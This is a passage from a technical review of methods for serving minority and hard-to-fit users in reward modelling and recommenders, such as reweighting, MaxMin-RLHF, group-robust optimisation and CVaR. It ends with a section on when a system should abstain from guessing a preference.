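MRM also gives more influence in step 4 to people who are still badly fitted after the adjustment. It multiplies user i's loss, L_i, by

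ω_i = σ((L_i − τ) / γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, τ is a threshold that separates the hardest users from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around that threshold. The main experiments set γ to 0.5 and set τ so that half the users in each update are above it.

These weights are mild. Each update in the main experiments uses only two users. If their average losses are 0.5 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.65 and their weights are 0.43 and 0.57, so the harder user counts about 1.35 times as much. (The paper's formula adds up the loss over a user's comparisons instead of averaging it. In that form, the weights would differ more, and people with more comparisons would tend to get higher ones.)

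MRM predicted 64.9% of choices correctly on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for a single shared reward model built on the same pretrained network. It also beat every other method among the worst-predicted 10%, 20% and 50% of users. The researchers then removed parts of MRM to see what each contributed. "Seen" users took part in training, and "unseen" users supplied only a few examples afterwards.

| Users | Version | All | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
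|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Full MRM | 64.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Seen | No extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.5% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Seen | No learned starting point | 63.1% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 51.2% |
| Unseen | Full MRM | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Unseen | No extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Unseen | No learned starting point | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |

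The extra weight raised accuracy for the worst tenth of seen users by 0.4 points, from 37.5% to 37.9%, and for the worst tenth of unseen users by 0.7 points. Both gains are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, which was typically about a point for the worst tenth. The average user gained almost as much, 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the gap between the average and the worst tenth hardly changed. The learned starting point added more, about two points for the worst tenth, but it also helped everyone about equally. Since chance alone can produce accuracy this low for the worst tenth on short tests, many of these users may not have had a preference that MRM missed.

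Concentrating harder on the worst-fitted users did not help them. With eight users in each update, the researchers set the threshold to pick out the hardest 50%, 20% or 10%. Accuracy was lowest at 10%, both overall and for the worst-fitted users, who had similar results at 20% and 50%. The hardest 10% of eight people is one person, so each update leaned towards someone who might have had a rare taste or might have been inconsistent. Very sharp weights, with γ close to zero, also gave poor results for both the average user and the worst-fitted tenth.

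The worst-served tenth of users did best when each update included eight users, but overall accuracy was highest with two, the number used in the main experiments. MRM might therefore do slightly more for tail users if its developers gave up some average accuracy. The tests cover only predictions of users' choices, not the responses that a language model would write with MRM's help.

### Stronger weights in recommender systems

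Recommender researchers had already tried much larger weights. In the doctoral thesis *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Li (2023) gave the most niche user between 5 and 80 times the weight of the most mainstream one, with weights falling smoothly in between according to each user's rank. The thesis also includes the earlier work with Urbano and Hanjalic on reviews.

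Li compared two ways of choosing which users to give more weight. One chose people whose choices overlapped least with everyone else's. The other trained an ordinary model and chose people for whom its recommendations were least accurate on data kept out of training. The table shows the change in recommendation quality (nDCG) when the largest weight was 80 times the smallest. The worst-served and best-served fifths are the users with the lowest and highest scores under the ordinary model.

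| Dataset | Who got more weight | Worst-served fifth | Best-served fifth | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Low accuracy | +3.9% | −1.1% | +0.8% |
| MovieLens 1M | Unusual choices | −0.7% | −3.6% | −3.1% |
| BeerAdvocate | Low accuracy | +3.0% | −2.5% | −2.5% |
| BeerAdvocate | Unusual choices | −2.6% | −4.1% | −4.9% |
| Amazon Digital Music | Low accuracy | +5.5% | −5.2% | +0.1% |
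| Amazon Digital Music | Unusual choices | +3.7% | −10.6% | −4.1% |
| Amazon Musical Instruments | Low accuracy | +4.5% | −2.9% | +0.1% |
| Amazon Musical Instruments | Unusual choices | +3.4% | −3.6% | −0.8% |

Giving more weight to users for whom the model was less accurate helped the worst-served fifth on all four datasets, and on three of them it did so without lowering the average score. On Digital Music, the best-served fifth lost 0.027 from a starting score of 0.53, about twice the 0.013 that the worst-served fifth gained from a starting score of 0.23, although the two changes are similar as percentages. Giving more weight to users with unusual choices did worse on every dataset, probably because many of them were already getting good recommendations.

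Some of the gains may be luck, because Li sorted users by the ordinary model's score on the same test items. Some people in the lowest fifth had probably just been unlucky, and a retrained model would tend to score better for them. The method also helped people with unusual tastes less reliably than people with low scores. When Li sorted users by how unusual their choices were, weighting by low accuracy improved results for the most unusual fifth by 3.1% on MovieLens but by only 0.2% on each Amazon dataset, and made them 2.9% worse on BeerAdvocate.

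Weights based on accuracy also require enough data to measure accuracy for each user. Li found that scores from one or two held-out items per user were too noisy, recommended at least four, and used at least five.

### Rescaling rewards by group

Developers can also apply weights after the reward model is finished, when they use its scores to train a language model. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average for that set. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each answer with past answers for the same group of users instead:

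advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

Here R is the answer's reward, and μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of all earlier rewards for preference group p. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely. Suppose a preference group's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and four new answers all score 0.5. Ordinary GRPO compares the four answers only with each other, so each gets an advantage of 0. The personalised version compares them with the group's earlier rewards, so each gets an advantage of (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 1.

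Wang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens 1M, where a language model had to pick from a short list the film a user watched next. They sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with ordinary GRPO to 75.7%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 points to 11.3. VPL was almost as accurate, at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points.

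The accuracy gain is statistically significant, but the evidence on fairness is weak. The gap narrowed by only about one point, while two nearly equivalent versions differed by about eight. Putting everyone in one group produced a gap of 10.1 points, and assigning people to the ten groups at random produced a gap of 18.4 points, though Wang and colleagues point out that the two should amount to nearly the same thing.

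Their explanation of the method also has a gap. They argue that ordinary GRPO learns too little from groups whose answers almost always pass or almost always fail. In their example, the average size of the advantage is 0.6 for groups with pass rates of 10% and 90%, and 1.0 for a group with a pass rate of 50%. But the personalised formula gives the same three figures, so this cannot be why the personalised method does better. A more likely reason is that it can still learn from a set of answers with identical rewards.

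The method tolerated some mistakes in the group labels. When Wang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels at random, accuracy fell only to 75.2%, and when they replaced half, it fell to 74.3%. But dividing people into 50 clusters widened the gap to 26.9 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to having too little data in each cluster. None of the clusters was chosen because its members had rare tastes. In another of their tests, the "preference groups" were the star ratings on book reviews.

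### Fairness terms in reward training

A fairness term lets the training process set the weights itself. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

L = L_choices + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap)

In the simplest version, the gap is the difference between two groups in the average probability that the reward model gives to people's actual choices. If the gap is larger than the developer allows, training raises λ, which makes closing the gap count for more. If the gap is smaller, λ falls towards zero.

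Suppose the average is 75% for one group and 60% for another, and the developer allows a gap of 5 points. The model can meet this limit by raising the lower average to 70% or by reducing the higher one to 65%. The ordinary loss discourages reducing the higher average, but nothing prevents this if the model lacks the capacity to serve both groups.

The developer needs to know which group each person belongs to, and the guarantee is weakest for small groups. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gap can exceed its target on new data. Part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's sample size, so it is ten times as large when that group has 100 samples as when it has 10,000.

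Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM but tested them on stereotypes and toxic language. On BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes, the simplest version of their method reduced one small model's bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.9% to 63.2%. This is useful evidence about stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether the reward model predicted anyone's preferences better. Some of the improvement may also come from training on PRISM by any method, because the comparison was with the original language model. In the PAFO study's simulated populations, which do include rare tastes, a fairness penalty hardly changed accuracy for minority users.

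### Choosing whom to upweight

When group labels match people's tastes, weighting by group is the simplest way to give tail users more weight. The labels do match in simulated data, where reweighting raised minority accuracy on DSP by three points and lowered majority accuracy by two. Zhao, Ni and colleagues argue that reweighting tends to shift error between groups like this instead of reducing it, although both groups gained on Personal-LLM. The labels available for real people are usually demographic, and extra weight for a demographic group goes mostly to members with common tastes.

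Developers can choose which users to upweight by rarity or high loss without needing labels, but a user who chooses at random can also look rare and have a high loss. In the 200-user example with one axis, the model can do no better than chance at predicting what the ten tail users will choose, so their average loss is 0.69. Now suppose someone taps at random and the model, with little data on them, treats them as a typical lover of brevity. If it predicts their choices with 88% confidence, this person's average loss is 1.13. A developer who upweights high losses would give them more weight than any of the ten.

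The table applies each rule to Ingrid, Tomasz and Bea, the imaginary users from the beginning, and to the ten humour-lovers.

| User | Upweighted for rarity? | Upweighted for high loss? | Could more weight help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, whose common taste has no axis | No | No, because the model predicts 80% of her choices | Yes, but at other users' expense |
| Tomasz, whose rare taste the model represents well | Yes | No | Hardly, because he is already well served |
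| Bea, who often taps at random | Probably, because she often disagrees with others | Yes | No |
| The ten humour-lovers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model has a spare axis |

Experiments on single comparisons confirm that high loss is a risky basis for giving data more weight. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that language models trained with DPO did better when the researchers left out the most difficult comparisons, those with the highest loss on a held-out check. The result held for all four models and both datasets, and difficult comparisons did more harm in the dataset known to contain wrong labels. The study measured general quality, so it could not show whether omitting these comparisons also removed rare preferences. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that ambiguous comparisons can be useful if training takes their difficulty into account.

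Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tested the choice directly. They took PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Mexico, and adapted a general reward model to each country. They then compared giving more weight to the choices that the general model found most surprising with giving those choices less. The formula for giving less is

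weight = min(1, e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/β))

Both rewards come from the general model, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. If β is 1 and the general model scores the rejected answer 2 points above the chosen one, the comparison gets 0.14 times the weight of one where the model scores the chosen answer higher.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries, for all test comparisons and for "distinctive" ones, where people's choices differed from the general model's predictions.

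| Training | All comparisons | Distinctive comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| More weight on large disagreements | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Less weight on large disagreements | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only disagreements, with less weight on large ones | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Giving extra weight to large disagreements between a person's choices and the general model gained 19 points on distinctive comparisons but lost more than five points overall. Oh and colleagues prefer to give large disagreements less weight, because they consider a choice more likely to be a mistake the more strongly it contradicts the model. That may be reasonable for whole countries, but a person with a rare taste will often contradict the model strongly and mean it. Oh and colleagues got their most balanced result by dropping the comparisons on which the model and the person already agreed, then reducing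 the weight of the largest disagreements among the rest.

The distinctive comparisons include people's mistakes as well as their real preferences, so higher accuracy on them isn't always an improvement.

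## Do minimax objectives protect the worst-off?

With reweighting, a developer decides in advance how much extra weight tail users get. A minimax objective lets the training process decide. It searches for the model whose largest loss is as small as possible:

minimise max_u L_u

Here L_u is the average loss for user or group u, and the maximum runs over all of them. Unlike ordinary training, minimax accepts a higher average loss if this lowers the loss of the worst-off user or group.

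### From the average user to the worst-off one

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these two goals. It is the average loss among the worst-off fraction α of users. Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_α = min over ξ of [ ξ + (1/(αN)) Σ max(0, L_u − ξ) ]

N is the number of users, and the best ξ is the loss that separates the worst-off fraction α of users from everyone else. Suppose four users have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and α is 0.5. With ξ at 3, the formula gives 3 + 7/2 = 6.5, which is the average of the two highest losses. CVaR is the average loss over all users when α is 1, and the loss of the single worst-off user when α is 1/N.

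In the 200-user example, if the model's one axis points at an angle θ away from brevity, the squared residual is sin²θ for each of the 190 brevity-lovers and cos²θ for each of the ten humour-lovers. Minimizing the larger of the two gives θ = 45°, where they are equal. Both groups then have a squared residual of 0.5, and the average rises from 0.05 at θ = 0 to 0.5.

The table shows the CVaR of the squared residual for the ordinary axis and for the 45-degree one.

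| Users included in the average | Axis on brevity | Axis at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off 50% | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off 10% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off 5% | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off user | 1.00 | 0.5 |

CVaR keeps the axis on brevity until α falls below 10%, which is twice the minority's share, and then turns it to 45 degrees. A developer who set α at 20% to be cautious would therefore give the ten in the minority no benefit.

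At 45 degrees, the model gives all 200 people the same reward function, which weights brevity and humour equally. If differences between answers in brevity and in humour are independent and follow the same bell curve, this function ranks 75% of pairs as any given user would. Under the same assumption, when the axis is on brevity, the model ranks 100% of pairs as the 190 would and 50% as the ten would.

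Minimax sacrifices less accuracy when tastes overlap. If the ten people each had the vector (0.6, 0.8), the minimax axis would lie halfway between the two tastes and leave everyone with a residual of 0.2. Adding a second axis brings both residuals to zero, so minimax and ordinary training choose the same model.

CVaR can also mean something different in work on language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that average over the worst responses to a prompt, and tail users may not be the ones who receive those responses.

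### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought this idea to language-model alignment. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. Because a single reward model averages the groups' preferences, its parameters must differ from those that suit group u:

mismatch ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

η is the group's share of the feedback, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent a response. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences. A smaller share makes the limit worse, but not by much. As a group shrinks from half the population to almost nothing, 1 − η only doubles. The limit is zero if the groups agree, however small one of them is.

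Chakraborty and colleagues then prove that the mismatch carries over to the language model's responses. Their remedy uses several reward models but still trains one language model for everyone:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Calculate the average reward that each group gets from the language model's current responses.
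4. Adjust the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, then return to step 3.

To show the problem, they trained a single reward model on choices by two groups of users whom GPT-4 simulated.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by 2:1, when the minority still makes up a third of users.

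The MaxMin-RLHF paper also tested language models on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it was trained from. Judged by the second group's preferences, models trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60%, 56% and 56% of comparisons. Models trained on a single reward from a population split 10:1 between the groups won 45% or 46%. The MaxMin-RLHF models also did slightly better by the first group's preferences.

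This comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF because it learned its two reward models from equal numbers of users in each group. Single-reward models trained on a 1:1 split had win rates of 52%, 54% and 53% for the second group, and MaxMin-RLHF scored eight, two and three points higher. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points. The method for finding groups sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but this test was also easy because neither group was rare.

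### Changing the weights during training

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply minimax without a separate reward model. (Their method shares its initials, GRPO, with the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization.) They build on DPO and treat training as a game between two players:

minimise over models, maximise over α: Σ α_g L_g

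L_g is the loss for group g. The weights α_g are nonnegative and add up to one. One player improves the model, and the other moves weight towards the groups with the highest losses. In simplified form, each step multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and then rescales all the weights. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, and η is 0.5. After one step, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. After ten steps, if the losses stay the same, they are 0.88 and 0.12.

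MaxMin-RLHF updates the model for the worst group alone and discards the others, while the method of Ramesh and colleagues gives every group some weight at every step. *APPA* (2026), which introduces another adaptive method, criticizes both for discarding the other groups, but that objection applies only to MaxMin-RLHF.

The method also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so one language model can answer different groups differently. Because the groups share the model's parameters, fitting one group better can mean fitting another worse, but they need not all receive the same compromise answer.

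Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that pure minimax may be too conservative, and offer a mixture:

L = (1 − χ) Σ μ_g L_g + χ max_g L_g

The fixed weights μ_g define the ordinary average. Setting χ to 0 gives that average, and setting it to 1 gives minimax. In the 200-user example with one axis, the result depends heavily on μ. If every user counts equally, the axis stays on brevity until χ reaches about 0.47 and then jumps to 45 degrees. If the two groups count equally, every angle has the same average, so even a tiny χ selects 45 degrees. Ramesh and colleagues leave choosing χ for a particular application to future work.

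In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the minimax method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training or training with weights that correct for group size. Its advantage over weighting by size was smaller when the groups differed only in size. It also helped when the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, a case in which weighting by size could not help.

They then trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on GlobalOpinionQA survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The minimax version had higher accuracy for the worst-served country and a smaller gap between countries. But in every training comparison, the preferred answer was a country's most common one, so higher accuracy for Egypt does not help an Egyptian who disagrees with the majority.

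### When the worst-off group is small

Minimax needs a good estimate of what the worst-off group wants, and small groups supply the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews, in which the majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants concise ones. The minority got worse responses as its share of the data fell, and it needed about 20% of the data before the two groups came close to parity.

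MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, so the upper bound on the model's error is proportional to 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from group u. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is trained on 100. Training then gives the most weight to the least reliable reward, which can make the language model's responses worse for everyone.

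SharedRep-RLHF uses the same structure as LoRe, with groups in place of individual users. The reward parameters for group u are

θ_u = B w_u

where everyone's data shape the shared layer B, and w_u holds the group's own weights. If both groups like correct answers, the majority's comparisons help the model to recognise correctness for the minority too.

Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group that depends on the total number of comparisons, N, instead of the group's own number, N_u. This bound cannot hold for the group's own weights, w_u, because it would mean that a group with no comparisons has a well-estimated reward, even though the data contain no information about its w_u. With a shared layer, the model has less to learn from a small group's data, but it still has to learn the group's weights from them.

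The experiments used two simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also concise. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step guidance. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and about 0.41 for mathematics.

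| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped when the minority was small. On reviews with a 1% minority, the majority's score also rose, from 0.45 to 0.69. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority when that group supplied at least 15% of the data, perhaps because the group's separate reward model then had enough to learn from. MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

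A third experiment, on dialogue, is less encouraging. The minority wanted only helpful responses, while the majority wanted mostly harmless ones. The majority had the lower score, so minimax should have helped the majority. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02, but the majority's fell from −0.12 to −0.33. Mukherjee and colleagues present the minority's gain as a success, but the result is worse by the minimax objective because the lowest group score fell.

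All three experiments have only two groups, and B has at least two columns, so the model can represent both tastes. The experiments therefore test whether sharing helps when data is scarce. They do not cover a group whose taste the model's axes cannot represent.

Developers can also collect more data from the people they serve badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes choosing whose feedback to collect by how much it would improve welfare across people. This could help a minority that supplies 1% of the comparisons more than changing the training objective would.

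### CVaR for individual users

Togashi and colleagues apply CVaR to individual users of a matrix-factorisation recommender, so they need no groups.

Plain CVaR is awkward to optimise because a user's influence switches abruptly between nothing and full weight as their loss crosses the cutoff. The researchers' algorithm, SAFER₂, smooths that switch:

1. Estimate the cutoff ξ between the worst-off users and the rest.
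2. Give each user a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their loss passes ξ.
3. Refit the user and item vectors with those weights, then return to step 1.

The weights in step 2 have the same shape as those Meta Reward Modeling gives to hard-to-learn users. A bandwidth setting controls how gradually the weights rise. Togashi and colleagues found that training became unstable when the rise was very steep and reverted to ordinary training when it was almost flat.

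The algorithm was tested on two MovieLens film datasets and the Million Song Dataset, with α set to 0.3. The largest has about 571,000 users. For each test user, the system received 80% of their choices as input and had to recommend the rest. The table shows recall, in percent, for lists of 50 recommendations.

| Dataset | Users | Ordinary training | Plain CVaR | SAFER₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | All | 47.00 | 44.95 | 48.04 |
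| MovieLens 1M | Worst-served 30% | 23.15 | 22.57 | 24.28 |
| MovieLens 20M | All | 52.75 | 50.31 | 53.08 |
| MovieLens 20M | Worst-served 30% | 20.88 | 19.75 | 21.52 |
| Million Song | All | 35.44 | 32.34 | 35.85 |
| Million Song | Worst-served 30% | 9.45 | 7.81 | 9.83 |

SAFER₂ improved both figures on every dataset, and it usually kept its advantage in a further test on 50 random splits of the smallest one. Plain CVaR did worse than ordinary training even for the users it was meant to help, because it learned much more slowly and had not converged after 50 passes through the data. A good objective is therefore not enough if the training algorithm optimizes it poorly.

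The gains are small, however. Recall rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points for the worst-served 30% and by 0.3 to 1.0 points for all users. The gap between the two hardly changed except on MovieLens 20M, where it narrowed by 0.3 points. Togashi and colleagues also choose the worst-served 30% separately for each method, from its own test results, so a higher figure for that group does not show that the same people got better recommendations. The group may also include people with typical tastes who scored badly by chance.

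### The worst-off may be noise

No model can get the long-run loss below 0.69 for someone who always taps at random. Suppose one such person joins the 200 users. With the axis on brevity, the ten humour-lovers also have a loss of 0.69, because the model can only guess their choices. Turning the axis to 45 degrees would lower their loss, but the largest loss in the population would still be 0.69. Minimax over individual users would therefore give no reason to turn the axis, so a single random tapper would be enough to remove the humour-lovers' protection.

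CVaR is more robust here. If α is 5%, it averages over about ten people, and the loss can fall for nine of them. Grouping users also averages out some noise, but the algorithm still has to identify the worst-off group correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method in which identifying that group requires extra data in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the group differs from the others, so halving Δ multiplies the extra data by 16.

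A developer could instead minimise the largest regret. A user's regret is how much lower their loss would be under a model of the same size fitted only to them. The random tapper's regret is zero, so only the ten would count. But few people supply enough comparisons for a developer to measure their regret.

### Groups can hide their own minorities

A minimax objective over groups protects only the groups the developer specifies. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which argues that averaging under-serves minorities, uses fixed clusters and leaves adaptive clusters to later work. Ramesh and colleagues use countries as their groups.

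Learning the groups from people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids demographic labels but can miss a small group. If the 190 vary enough, a two-cluster method may split them and put the ten with 95 others. If the loss is then 0.69 for each of the ten and 0.30 for each of the 95, the cluster's average is only 0.34, so minimax does little to help the ten. Applying minimax to individual users avoids this problem but makes the noise problem worse.

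### What other people lose

In the 200-user example, minimax reduces the residual by 0.5 for each of the ten minority users and raises it by 0.5 for each of the other 190, for a total decrease of 5 and a total increase of 95. Minimax would choose the same axis even if the minority were one person in a million. If no model can help the worst-off group, pure minimax also gives no weight to how well the model serves everyone else, as long as nobody else has a higher loss than that group.

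A developer can fix the second problem by using average loss to choose between models with the same worst case. The first problem calls for a limit on the sacrifice. Ramesh and colleagues' χ is one way to set that limit, and PAFO aims to help minority users without harming the majority. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses "harm-bounded" alignment, among other objectives. With one axis and no overlap, though, limiting the harm to each majority user also limits each minority user's gain to the same amount. If no majority user's residual may exceed 0.1, the ten can gain at most 0.1 each.

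Ordinary training also involves a value judgment, since it lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that MaxMin-RLHF makes the rule for combining preferences more explicit. If minimax makes results much worse for the majority, the developer also learns that the model probably needs another axis.

### Comparing losses between people

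To find the worst-off group, a developer must compare rewards across people, but people's choices between answers do not fully determine those rewards. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model changes none of its predictions but could move that group from worst-off to best-off. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in the AAAI version of their paper and reply that their linear form for rewards restricts the models enough to make comparisons well defined. The linear form does prevent adding a constant to every reward, but a reward of 2 may still mean different things to different groups.

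Ramesh and colleagues avoid the constant by using losses instead of rewards. But people who choose less consistently have higher losses, so they can look badly served even when the model serves them well. Using regret would correct for this if the developer could measure it.

Another option is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together instead of taking the lowest one. Doubling the scale of one group's benefits doesn't change which model scores best, although the developer must still decide what counts as zero benefit. *Who Should We Listen to More?* cites work in which Zhong and colleagues train models on this objective, as well as on average and worst-case welfare. In the 200-user example, if each person's benefit is the share of their preferences that the axis captures, maximising Nash welfare turns the axis by about 13 degrees. The axis then captures 95% of each majority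 user's preferences and 5% of each humour-lover's, matching the groups' shares of the population.

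## When should a system decline to guess what a person prefers?

A system should guess only if the expected harm of a wrong guess is less than the cost of doing something else. If p is the chance that the guess is right, it should guess when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess < cost of not guessing

If a wrong guess bothers someone ten times as much as a question does, the system should guess only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Reward models estimate this probability with the Bradley–Terry rule, but the estimate can be badly wrong for someone with unusual preferences.

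Abstention means declining to act on a prediction, and the idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system does predict, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. A system that predicts 60 of 100 choices and gets 48 of them right has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 80%. Developers often pick a target coverage and then adjust the confidence threshold after training to reach it, a step that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls coverage-calibration.

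Declining to guess usually raises average accuracy. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies models that predict whether students will answer correctly. Passing the models' most uncertain 20% of cases to a teacher raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

### What to do instead of guessing

A system that declines to guess a preference still has to respond somehow. It has four main options:

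- It can use the population model. This costs the person no effort, but it is the worst fallback for someone with a rare taste, whose choices it may predict less accurately than a coin toss would.
- It can ask the person. This takes time and attention, and the answer helps only if the question concerns the right quality.
- It can show several answers. The person has more to read and may not like any of them, because answers from existing models tend to lean towards the same values.
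- It can collect more comparisons before personalising at all. The person then does 10 or 20 small tasks before seeing any benefit, and no number of comparisons will supply a missing axis.

Methods for choosing which questions to ask share that last weakness. The methods in *T-POP* (2025) and in the work of Shenfeld and colleagues choose comparisons by how uncertain the system is about the user's preference parameters. In a low-rank model, those parameters are only the weights on the shared axes, so Ingrid, who wants the best case against her own opinion, would get questions about length and formality instead.

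People seem to want a system to check a preference when it has reason to doubt it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. In some conversations the user's preference was clear, in others it had become doubtful (as when a lover of savoury food mentions exploring bakeries), and in others newer evidence had replaced it.

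| Reply | Preference clear | Preference doubtful | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Questions were unpopular with annotators when the answer was already clear. When it was unclear, annotators were split almost evenly over whether the system should ask, check or offer options, so there is no single best fallback. But they were judging conversations without having to answer the questions themselves, which probably makes questions seem less of a burden than they are.

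### Abstaining can make accuracy worse for a minority

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied systems that abstain when confidence is low. For a choice between two options, they define confidence as ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives its own prediction. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this is half the difference between the two rewards. The margin equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the system abstains whenever the margin lies between −τ and τ.

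Suppose margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.77 for the majority and −0.43 for the minority. Without abstention, the model is right 78% of the time for the majority and 33% for the minority, about what GPO scored in the DSP simulation. If the model abstains when the margin is smaller than 1 in either direction, it predicts only when p is at least 88%.

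- For the majority, 40.9% of margins are above 1 and 3.8% are below −1. Selective accuracy is 40.9/44.7, or 91%.
- For the minority, 7.6% are above 1 and 28.4% are below −1. Selective accuracy is 7.6/36.1, or 21%.

If the minority makes up 15% of users, overall accuracy rises from 71% to 83%, and a developer who looks only at that figure will conclude that abstention works.

As the model's confidence rises, its predictions become more accurate for the majority and less accurate for the minority. With these bell curves, the odds that a prediction with confidence c is right are e^(2μc), where μ is the group's mean margin. At a confidence of 2, the model gives its prediction a 98% probability of being right, but the prediction is right 96% of the time for the majority and 15% of the time for the minority. Raising the confidence threshold therefore removes the minority's most accurate predictions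 first.

Jones and colleagues prove that selective accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at one half or above, and falls steadily if it starts below. The proof assumes that the distribution of margins is symmetric around its mean and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative curve bends downwards everywhere to the left of the mean. Bell curves and uniform distributions meet both conditions. If accuracy falls for a symmetric distribution, it also falls for a version skewed towards errors.

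A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind the majority. If the minority's mean margin were 0.25, the same threshold would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68%, but its gap with the majority would grow from 18 points to 23.

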